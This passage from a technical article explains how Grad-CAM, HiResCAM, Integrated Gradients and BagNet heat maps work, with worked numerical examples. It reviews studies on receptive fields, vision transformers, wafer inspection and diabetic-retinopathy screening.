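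Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero. All its other weights are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, as they might be before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected value of a Grad-CAM cell satisfies

E[map(i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

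Here V is the number of filters, τ is the spread of the random weights, and h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling. The last factor, ‖m‖, measures the brightness of the pixel patch under the cell. The bound is positive for any patch that isn't entirely black, including patches in the lower half.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem shows that, averaged over many untrained networks, Grad-CAM gives a value above zero to every part of the picture with some activity in it. The weights are centred on zero, so a cell's total before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, which leaves an average above zero. In any one network a given cell may well be blank, so the theorem is weaker than their conclusion that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the picture with some activity in it. They name the restriction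 to untrained networks as the main limitation of their analysis and address it with the experiment on the trained network.

### Why ResNet escapes the fault at its last layer

A defender of Grad-CAM can reply that this problem doesn't affect the many networks that end as CAM requires, with global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer. These include ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. The masking used on VGG-16 can't be reproduced in their final layers. Pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so no later weight applies to a particular position, and setting weights to zero can't remove the bottom rows without removing the whole feature map.

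This reply is correct for the last convolutional layer, but it doesn't cover maps from earlier layers, which people sometimes use because they have more cells. An earlier layer's output goes through more filters and ReLUs before it reaches the score, and whether a ReLU lets a response through depends on what else is nearby. The gradients therefore differ from cell to cell, and averaging them loses information even in a ResNet. Users can check their own network by comparing the gradients within each feature map at the chosen layer. If they are all equal, the averaging has changed nothing.

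A map can avoid the averaging fault and still not show why the network chose one class over a similar one. Finer-CAM (2025) addresses this problem with a method that, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, explains the difference between the target class's score and that of a similar class.

In the original example with pooling, the weights for "cat" were 2 and −1, and the score was 2. If the weights for "lynx" are 2 and −2, its score is 1. A₁ supports both classes equally, so it cancels when the "lynx" score is subtracted from the "cat" score. A₂ remains because it counts against "lynx" more than against "cat". The map for the difference therefore has its hot spots in the top right and bottom left, the two cells that are blank on the ordinary "cat" map.

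Eshghi and colleagues report that Finer-CAM locates objects better than the ordinary methods on datasets of bird species and car models. But the map depends on which comparison class is chosen, and it is most useful when the two classes look alike. Finer-CAM also works on top of an existing method. If that method is Grad-CAM, Finer-CAM has the same averaging fault in a network without pooling.

### Saturation and completeness

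Even the gradient of a single cell can misrepresent what the cell contributed. Suppose the score rises by 3 points for each unit of a cell's response until the response reaches 2, and then stays at 6. If the response is 4, changing it slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0. HiResCAM gives the cell no heat, although the whole score of 6 depends on it. Grad-CAM leaves the cell out too if nothing else in its feature map affects the score. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input.

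Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax, which avoids the saturation caused by a probability close to 100%. But saturation can also occur deeper inside the network.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured it in Inception, another image classifier, by dimming pictures and comparing each layer's responses with those at full brightness. In the deepest layer, which has 50,176 responses, the pattern was almost the same at any brightness above 60%. Its cosine distance from the full-brightness pattern, which would be 0 if the two were identical, was below 0.01. Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of the responses, but a second measure that includes strength also levelled off.

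A method called Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by following the score all the way from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change:

contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the score, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the response goes from 0 to 4. The gradient is 3 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so its average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives the correct 6 points.

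The contributions from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. With all-zero feature maps as the baseline, CAM also has this property for its own kind of network, and HiResCAM has it for networks with one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM generally lacks it. In the example with the unused bottom row, Grad-CAM's cells add up to 4 before the ReLU, while the score is 5.

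*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) applies the same idea to heat maps. Its tests on PASCAL VOC 2007 showed small gains in faithfulness. When VGG-16 received only the features that the map marked as important, its confidence fell by 47.96% on average, compared with 49.47% for ordinary Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.49% and 35.80%. One score for how well the maps fitted the objects' boxes improved more clearly on VGG-16, from 51.7% to 55.6%, but it measures location rather than faithfulness. Either saturation seldom distorts Grad-CAM maps much, or these tests don't detect the distortion.

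Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match its fixed baseline. If the baseline is a black picture, for example, the black fur of a cat gets no credit. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) instead draws many baselines from a collection of real pictures, adds some noise and averages the results.

In a later paper, *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) look for the weights with the lowest infidelity, which is the mismatch between the score change an explanation predicts when the input is altered and the change that actually occurs. They report a proof that completeness is necessary and sufficient for such weights. It follows that variants based on SmoothGrad, which average the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, cannot be optimal by this standard.

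These methods are meant to fix saturation, but they can still have the averaging fault. The 2024 formula from Buono and colleagues still averages over all positions to get one weight per feature map. A method that does this can still put heat on the bottom right cell of the example.

In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) call completeness neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It isn't sufficient because anyone can rescale a worthless map to add up to the right total. In the example, a map with 1.25 in each of the four cells sums to the correct score of 5 but doesn't show where the score came from. They also point out that several well-regarded methods do well in tests without being complete.

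The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Buono and colleagues are concerned with the best possible result on one measure, infidelity, which involves many different alterations of the input. What Haddad and colleagues criticise is a single total for the whole picture. Their own method asks for more: the values within a region should add up to the network's response when only that region is visible.

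They acknowledge that no map can always meet this demand for every region. For example, the invented network gains 6 points only when the fish and the hands appear together. Either one alone gets 0, so no pair of values for the two regions can match those scores and also add up to 6.

### Smoothness and faithfulness

Another criticism concerns the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps. The gradients of a class score with respect to the pixels usually form a grainy pattern that is hard to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) argues that this grain partly reflects how abruptly the output of a ReLU network can change, sometimes because of individual pixels. On this account, a method that smooths the picture in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network.

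They call this discrepancy the explanation gap. To estimate it, they compute the average spatial frequency of a map, which is high if the values change quickly from pixel to pixel, and compare it with that of the raw gradients. Of the six methods they tested on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, 0.130, followed by Guided Backpropagation with 0.031. Grad-CAM also had the largest gap on a vision transformer, 0.041, where no other method exceeded 0.003. On a small ReLU network, SmoothGrad had a slightly larger gap than Grad-CAM, 0.104 compared with 0.097. The units are meaningful only in such comparisons.

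These figures show that Grad-CAM smooths a great deal, but they are weak evidence that its maps are wrong. The raw gradients have a gap of zero by definition, even though saturation can make them misleading. The measure depends only on how fine a map's pattern is, so shifting or rotating the map makes no difference, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. An upside-down copy of the raw gradients would therefore also have a gap of zero, despite marking the wrong places. Grad-CAM's largest gap was on ResNet-50, even though a map from that network's last layer divides the positive evidence among the cells exactly as the network does. The gap there reflects the difference between a few coarse cells and many thousands of pixels.

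Their remedy, which changes the network instead of the explanation, may be the more useful part of their work. They trained the small network with a version of the ReLU that has no sharp corner. The average frequency of its raw gradients fell from 0.390 to 0.202, so the maps became less grainy without any smoothing afterwards. Grad-CAM's gap on this network shrank from 0.097 to 0.025.

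## What one cell of the last layer says about the image

For a ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map from the last layer divides the positive evidence among 49 cells in the same way as the network does. People see the map laid over a photograph and take a hot cell to mean that the pixels beneath it mattered, which is correct only if the cell's value depends mainly on those pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field is much larger.

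### How receptive fields grow

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width r of a receptive field:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of cells the filter moves at each step. The product of the earlier layers' strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in layer l's input. Layer l widens the receptive field by kₗ − 1 times that distance.

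VGG-16 starts with two convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters, which widen the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3 and then 5. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each block of 2 by 2 cells. It adds 1 pixel, for a total of 6, and doubles the distance between cells to 2 pixels. From here each 3 by 3 filter adds 4 pixels instead of 2, so the next two layers bring the width to 10 and 14. In the last of the five blocks, the cells are 16 pixels apart and every convolutional layer adds 32 pixels:

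| Last convolutional layer of | Cells | Square under each cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 pixel wide | 5 pixels wide |
| Block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |

A cell near the middle of the last layer can therefore respond to about 77% of the picture. The software library that Araujo and colleagues released with their article lists a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. That is more than twice the width of the picture, so each of the 49 cells can in principle depend on every pixel.

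### Why central pixels count for more

Only pixels inside the receptive field can affect the cell, and they don't all have the same influence. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters produce a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Along one row, the number of routes from each of the seven pixels to the cell is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

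Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in deep networks this influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They call the area with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. For n layers with equal weights, filters k pixels wide and a stride of 1, its radius (one standard deviation) is

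√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With 15 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 31 pixels wide and the effective radius is 3.2 pixels. With 60 layers, the theoretical width is 121 pixels, but the effective radius only doubles, to 6.3 pixels.

The derivation is for simple networks, and Luo and colleagues needed extra assumptions to extend it to random weights and ReLUs. In the artificial networks they measured, the effective receptive field grew roughly with the square root of depth, as predicted. They also found that larger strides widen the field, that the shortcuts around layers in a ResNet narrow it, and that training tends to widen it.

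These results make it more reasonable to link a cell to its place in the picture, but only loosely. The same calculation for VGG-16, with equal weights and pooling treated as averaging, gives an effective radius of about 26 pixels, so only about a twentieth of the influence on a last-layer cell would come from the 16 by 16 pixels beneath it. A trained VGG-16 will differ, but its weights would have to favour the centre very strongly for that square to dominate.

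The bell curve is also an average. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes getting a clean curve by adding up positive gradients over many pictures. In a single photograph, a pixel's influence depends on the content. A cell over a cow may respond strongly because of grass 60 pixels away, even if pixels at that distance usually matter little.

### What enlargement adds

Enlarging a 7 by 7 map turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixel values. With bilinear interpolation, the hottest point can only be at the centre of one of the 49 cells. A single hot cell with blank neighbours becomes a soft blob 64 pixels across, more than a quarter of the picture's width, regardless of the size of the thing the network responded to.

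The enlarged map can also be slightly out of place. Networks usually pad each layer's input with zeros around the edge so that filters can be centred on the outermost cells. Araujo and colleagues show that if every filter has an odd width and the padding on each side is half that width, rounded down, the receptive fields are centred on the first pixel and then at regular steps. Common versions of ResNet-50 meet this condition, which puts the centres at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Enlargement normally places the cells' values at the centres of their squares, at about pixels 16, 48, 80 and so on up to 208, so the heat map is about half a cell too low and too far to the right. VGG-16 doesn't have this offset, because its 2 by 2 pooling moves the receptive fields to the centres of the squares.

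Wide receptive fields and enlargement explain the large blank area on HiResCAM's maps in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The five rows of cells that their network could use cover 80 pixel rows in the enlarged map, and interpolation adds 8 more, so everything from row 89 down is blank. But the receptive fields of the fifth row reach down to pixel row 170, so the network could still use pixels in part of the blank area.

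The 82 rows in between make up 37% of the picture. Pixels there can affect the score, although the map is blank. HiResCAM correctly gives the unused cells a value of zero, but a blank cell doesn't mean that the pixels below it have no effect. Much of this area is near the edge of the receptive fields, so its influence is probably weak on average, but not zero.

### Choosing another layer

In an earlier layer, each cell depends on a smaller part of the image. The end of VGG-16's fourth block has four times as many cells as the last layer, and their receptive fields are less than half as wide. But a map made from an earlier layer leaves more of the network's computation after it, and in that computation a response to grass may affect the score only because there is a response to a cow next to it. Grad-CAM's averaging fault can then return, even in a ResNet.

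Grad-CAM maps from two layers can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly, because they describe different stages of the computation. Readers need to know which layer a map comes from to interpret it.

### Vision transformers

The choice is much wider for a vision transformer, which has no convolutional feature maps. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. In each of the model's 12 blocks, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. After the last block, only the class token goes to the classifier.

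To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, one can arrange the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treat the first number of every token as one feature map, the second number as another, and so on. The result looks like a map from VGG-16, but the link between a cell and its patch is weaker. Already in the first block, a patch token can take in information from anywhere in the picture, whereas a convolutional cell's receptive field widens gradually. Wall and colleagues point out that repeated attention mixes information across all tokens, so deeper tokens are often no longer strictly local. They also note that the grid is only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space in this way.

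Another way is to combine attention weights, usually the class token's weights on each patch token, with their gradients. A high attention weight means that the class token received a lot of information from that patch token. It doesn't show whether the information originally came from that patch of the image.

Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer block that could supply the values for a Grad-CAM map, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the block's final output. Either the gradients of the patch tokens or those of the class token can weight these values. With 12 blocks, this makes 144 possible maps for one picture and one class, before counting the different ways to combine each block's parallel sets of attention weights.

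Wall and colleagues computed many of these maps for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps centred on the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last one. Some maps from the last block were nearly blank because the patch tokens can't affect the score after that block's attention step, so their gradients are zero. One picture can't establish which map is the most faithful, and Wall and colleagues don't claim that it does, but the differences show that "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to more than one calculation.

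Their audit looked at how often published papers say which calculation they used. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 from two open repositories of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*, screened these by hand, and read the 175 that had actually applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to such a network. The papers gave the following support for their method:

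| Support for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or variants for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Own justification, or an explicit reference to earlier work on transformers | 26 |
| A reference to such work, without saying that the paper used its method | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| No reference for Grad-CAM | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described distinct adaptations and the other 13 reused one of these. Wall and colleagues found that the descriptions of several adaptations did not specify exactly where in the block the values came from, what happened to the class token, or whether the software combined the sets of attention weights before or after applying the gradients.

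The audit measures how completely papers describe their use of Grad-CAM, not whether the maps are faithful to the model. Some of the 101 papers may have used a sensible adaptation without describing it, and the sample covers only a few publication venues. But when a paper describes its map incompletely, readers can't repeat the calculation or rule out that the researchers picked the best-looking of many versions. This matters more when the map is part of the evidence. Of the papers, 17 used Grad-CAM for quantitative analysis or evaluation, and another 23 made it part of their method.

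### Misplaced and blank maps in wafer inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests heat maps on a task where the relevant pattern is often easy to see. The networks had to sort wafer maps, small pictures of a silicon wafer that mark which chips failed, into nine classes, such as failures in the centre, a ring at the edge, or no pattern. Each picture was resized to 64 by 64 pixels.

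Jia and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for three of the study's four networks. DenseNet121 is an ordinary convolutional network, the ResNet18 had an added attention module called CBAM, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps its values in a shrinking spatial grid, much as a convolutional network does. For the fourth, a standard vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across all the blocks to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token.

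On a wafer with failures in the centre, the Grad-CAM map for DenseNet121 was hottest in the lower left corner. An occlusion map for the same network and wafer highlighted the centre, so the network did depend on the failures there. For ResNet18, the Grad-CAM map of a centre-failure wafer was almost blank. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients weren't zero and attributed such blank maps to the ReLU, which had left almost no positive values. This can happen even for the class the network predicts, because the highest score can still be negative.

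Two wafers could be unlucky examples, but a larger test points the same way. Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero in order of heat, from hottest to coolest, and recorded the average probability of the predicted class along the way. A lower figure is better, since removing the pixels that matter first should make the probability drop early. They compared each map with a random order and with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and records the effect. The results for 198 wafer maps and one trained copy of each network were:

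| Network and method | Heat map | Random order | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |

For the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked the pixels about as well as chance. RISE did much better on the same networks, so the networks relied on particular pixels that a heat map could have found.

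Jia and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM did badly because it reconstructs importance from gradients, whereas Attention Rollout uses the transformer's own attention weights. They also mention that Grad-CAM's maps are coarser, which seems the better explanation for ResNet18. If this network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as the standard design does, its last-layer Grad-CAM map divides the positive evidence correctly among the cells, but there are very few cells. Jia and colleagues give a 2 by 2 grid for Swin-Tiny, and the standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink an image by the same factor of 32.

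A map with four cells always has its hottest point in one quadrant, never in the centre. This is consistent with ResNet18's typical map, which is described as a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Each cell's receptive field is also far wider than the wafer map, so the cell's value may have little to do with the quadrant beneath it.

The results therefore shouldn't be applied directly to networks with 49 or 196 cells. They also depend on how the pixels are removed. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best result, 0.559, and ViT-Tiny, at 0.693, fell almost level with Swin-Tiny in last place. They argue that zero is the natural choice for wafer maps, where it represents the background, and that blurring can leave part of a cluster of failures visible.

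The results differed on Jia and colleagues' second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. Grad-CAM beat RISE on the same three networks it had been used on before, scoring 0.413 to RISE's 0.886 on ResNet18, for example, while Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny did worse than RISE. These photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, so the same 32-fold reduction left 8 by 8 cells in the last layer. The larger number of cells may have helped, but the networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet and had only two classes to tell apart, so the cause is unclear. Jia and colleagues propose repeating the wafer experiment at 128 by 128 pixels, which would raise the number of cells from four to 16 without changing the task.

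## How BagNet computes its map, and what the map leaves open

BagNet limits each cell's receptive field to a small patch, so its heat map can split the class score among parts of the picture. In most ordinary networks, the receptive fields are so wide that a heat map can split the score only among cells.

### From bags of words to bags of patches

BagNet's name comes from bag-of-words document classification, which counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in a document and ignores word order. Bag-of-features classifiers do the same with pictures, counting "visual words", which are clusters of similar small details. A second program then predicts the class from the counts. According to Brendel and Bethge, these classifiers reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75% on ImageNet before deep networks replaced them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures whose correct class is among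 the classifier's five highest-scoring ones.

If the second program is linear, its answers are easy to trace. For example, if each detail that looks like a spoke adds 2 points to "bicycle", ten of them add 20 points, whatever else is in the picture.

BagNet keeps this simple sum but uses a deep network to compute the features. Brendel and Bethge built it from ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the values of all feature maps at one position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. The 3 by 3 filters that remain in BagNet-33 widen the receptive field from 1 pixel to 33, adding 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. Without the last of these filters, the receptive field is 17 pixels wide, and without the last two it is 9.

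BagNet then classifies a picture in four steps:

1. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, the patch's features.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these features into the patch evidence, one number per class.
3. The average of a class's patch evidence over the whole picture is the class score.
4. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

BagNet has no vocabulary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge mention that they could add one, but they saw no benefit for interpretability.

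### An exact split by patch

The mean of a class's heat map equals the class score, for the same algebraic reason that CAM is exact. The original BagNet averaged the features before applying the linear classifier, so users had to run individual patches through the network to get a map. *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (Djoumessi, Ilanchezian et al., 2023) swapped the two steps, so its version produces the map in the same pass as the prediction.

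Each cell in a BagNet map depends on much less of the picture than a cell in a CAM map does. Brendel and Bethge note that CAM's cells draw on the whole picture, which leaves it unclear how a CAM map relates to the pixels. In a BagNet, changing pixels outside a 33 by 33 pixel patch has no effect on that patch's evidence, so the same patch would get the same evidence in any other picture.

This makes some occlusion tests predictable. If two regions are further apart than the width of a patch, no patch overlaps both, so greying out both lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from greying out each one alone. The invented network that gains 6 points only when the fish and the hands appear together therefore could not be a BagNet, unless at least one patch covers part of each.

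### Accuracy, speed and telling patches

On ImageNet, BagNet-33 reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, compared with the 90.1% Brendel and Bethge give for VGG-16. BagNet-17, whose patches are a thirteenth of the picture's width, reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Restricting the model to small patches lowers accuracy, but much less than one might expect for a classifier that ignores how the parts of an object fit together.

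BagNet is also slower because it shrinks the picture less before the last layer. It processed about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. BagNet-33's patches start every 8 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a map of 24 by 24 cells, which is more detailed than ResNet-50's 7 by 7.

To find out what the networks had learned, Brendel and Bethge ran them on all of ImageNet's validation pictures and collected the patches with the most evidence for each class. They kept patches from pictures of the class separate from patches from other pictures, which show how mistakes happen. Besides the fingers for "tench", they found that text, which also occurs on T-shirts and websites, was the main evidence for "book jacket". The main evidence for "groom" was the place where the suit meets the neck. Flamingos' beaks led to confusion with storks, and typewriter keys often counted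 as evidence for a handheld computer. BagNet-33 classified one picture of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", and the patches with the most evidence for that class showed the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber.

These patches are extreme cases, and each has little weight in the average. With 576 patches, even one with an evidence of 50 adds only 0.09 points to the class score. Brendel and Bethge also replaced each patch's evidence with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. Much of the classification therefore depends on how many patches exceed a certain level of evidence, not on how high the strongest ones go, so a large area of moderate heat can matter more than a small red spot.

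### Inside a patch

The averaging is transparent, but the calculation of each patch's evidence is not. A deep network calculates that evidence from the 3,267 numbers in a patch of 33 by 33 pixels in three colours, and any pixel in the patch can interact with any other. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for the way the model combines evidence from patches.

In the tench example, the evidence could come from the fingers, from the greenish background, or only from the two together. The heat map would be the same in all three cases. BagNet makes it easier to find out which is true, because it computes each patch's evidence from that patch alone. One can edit the patch, such as by changing its background to blue, and run it through the network by itself.

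Such tests require some idea of what to change. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues studied how deep networks can tell a person's gender from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists usually consider almost impossible. Their BagNet did about as well as a more complicated network, so small patches contain enough information for the task. But if specialists don't know of any difference between male and female retinas, they can use a map of the most informative patches to decide where to look, but not to identify what is there.

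### Overlapping patches

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of BagNet-33 that uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each starting 8 pixels after the last. Away from the edges of the picture, every pixel therefore belongs to at least 16 patches, which makes it impossible to tell from the map how much evidence comes from a given pixel.

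Two networks can produce the same heat map using different pixels. In a row of three pixels, a, b and c, one patch covers a and b, and another covers b and c. Both patches have an evidence value of 4 in both networks. In the first network, all the evidence comes from b. In the second, it comes from a in one patch and c in the other. Painting over b removes all the evidence in the first network and none in the second, so no rule for dividing the map among the pixels could be right for both.

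Overlap also makes small features look large. A dark dot one pixel wide can raise the evidence of all 16 patches that contain it, producing a hot area of 4 by 4 cells, which is 32 pixels wide on the enlarged map. Outlining a whole patch is less misleading than colouring its centre, and Djoumessi and colleagues used outlines when they showed the model's evidence to ophthalmologists.

### Same predictions, different maps

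A more basic problem is that a network's predictions don't determine its map for a single class. Suppose a BagNet has four patches and two classes, A and B. A second BagNet is identical, except that the evidence for both classes is 8 points higher in the bottom right patch:

| Patch | A | B | A, second network | B, second network | A − B, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
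| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Class score (mean) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Both networks give A a probability of 0.731, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Yet the map for A peaks in the top left for the first network and in the bottom right for the second. Each map accounts exactly for its network's score for A, but the bottom right patch does not affect the choice between A and B in either network, as the difference map shows.

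This can happen in a real BagNet without any change to its design. The linear classifier has one weight per class for each of the 2,048 features. If one feature responds to blue sky, adding the same amount to that feature's weight for every class adds equal evidence for all classes wherever there is sky. The probabilities stay the same for every picture, but if the amount is large enough, the sky becomes the hottest part of every class's map.

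Ordinary training limits this problem to some extent. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so under plain gradient descent its changes to the classes' weights for a feature add up to zero. The average weight over all classes therefore stays near its starting value, which is usually close to zero, and the map for one class is roughly a comparison with the average of all classes. This is a reason not to expect large shifts in the ImageNet BagNets, but a comparison with the average of 1,000 classes may still not explain why a network predicted "tench" rather than another fish. The patches that Brendel and Bethge collected had the highest evidence for "tench" by itself. Fingers favour "tench" over a second fish only if they raise the "tench" score more than the other fish's score, which can be checked by subtracting one class's map from the other's. Contrastive methods such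 as Finer-CAM use the same kind of subtraction.

### The same problem in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also starts from the score of a single class. Adding the same function of the picture to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes each score's gradient by the gradient of that function, which can be anything. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude from this that the scores and gradients of individual classes are meaningless on their own, and they list the Grad-CAM paper among the work that relies on them.

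In the earlier pooling example, the weights for "cat" were 2 for A₁ and −1 for A₂. Adding 3 to every class's weight for A₂ raises the "cat" weight for A₂ to 2 but doesn't change the network's probabilities for any picture. The Grad-CAM map still has 1 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right. The other two cells were blank because they counted as evidence against "cat", but they now have 0.75 and 0.25 and count as evidence for it.

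Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They summed the responses in the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added it to every class score. In their examples, the Grad-CAM maps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the upper left corner. They point out that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice because the network's outputs stay the same. The examples don't show that maps from unaltered networks are misleading.

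When Lerma and Lucas computed the maps from the probabilities instead of the scores, the change to the network had no effect, because the gradient of a probability already includes the comparison with the other classes. With two classes, it equals P(A) · P(B) times the gradient of A − B. The factor P(A) · P(B) makes the gradient almost vanish when the network is confident, but it is the same for every cell, so rescaling the map removes it. The numbers can still become too small for the software to handle accurately.

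Single-class gradients often pick out sensible features in practice, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because the class scores also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. In their experiments on small photographs, training that improved this hidden model made the pixel gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and training that worsened it had the opposite effect. They didn't test Grad-CAM maps, but if the same is true of those maps, a neat map of a cat may partly reflect what cats look like in general rather than what made the network choose "cat" over "lynx".

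### Sparse BagNets

Most models based on BagNet are for medical images, where the signs of disease can be tiny. In diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the eye leaves small spots on the retina. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained a BagNet to detect the disease in 2023, its maps were cluttered with positive and negative evidence in areas without lesions. They added to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all patch evidence. The network can reduce this penalty by setting the evidence of unimportant patches to zero, so the penalty changes the model's decision as well as the map.

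The penalty also discourages shifts like the one in the example, where the absolute values add up to 12 for the first network and 28 for the second. But with only two classes, different maps can still have the same penalty and give the same prediction. For example, the top left patch could have evidence of 4 for A and 0 for B, or 0 for A and −4 for B. The patch would be hot on A's map in the first case and blank in the second. It therefore helps to read a sparse map for "diseased" together with the map for "healthy".

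The researchers compared three networks, first on separating eyes that need a referral from those that don't, and then on assigning five grades of severity. Sensitivity is the share of referable eyes that the network detected:

| Network | Accuracy, referral | Sensitivity, referral | Accuracy, five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| BagNet without penalty | 93.6% | 77.9% | 86.4% |
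| Sparse BagNet | 92.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |

The penalty caused this loss but made the maps much cleaner. On 15 pictures where an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, 79.1% of the sparse BagNet's patches with positive evidence contained a lesion, compared with 21.9% without the penalty.

The sparse BagNet didn't recognise a single severe case, the second-highest of the five grades, and labelled about 95% of them as moderate. This failure barely affects the overall accuracy because severe cases make up only 3% of the pictures. Djoumessi and colleagues suspect that the design is unsuited to the larger lesions of this grade. However, the BagNet without the penalty has patches of the same size and got 52% of the severe cases right, so the penalty is probably at least part of the cause.

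The results were better for early screening, which separates healthy eyes from those with any retinopathy. In the 2025 study by Djoumessi and colleagues, a sparse BagNet had an accuracy of 90.6%, comparable to a ResNet-50, but missed 29% of the diseased eyes. Of its high-evidence regions, 96.0% contained a marked lesion.

### Comparing patches with examples

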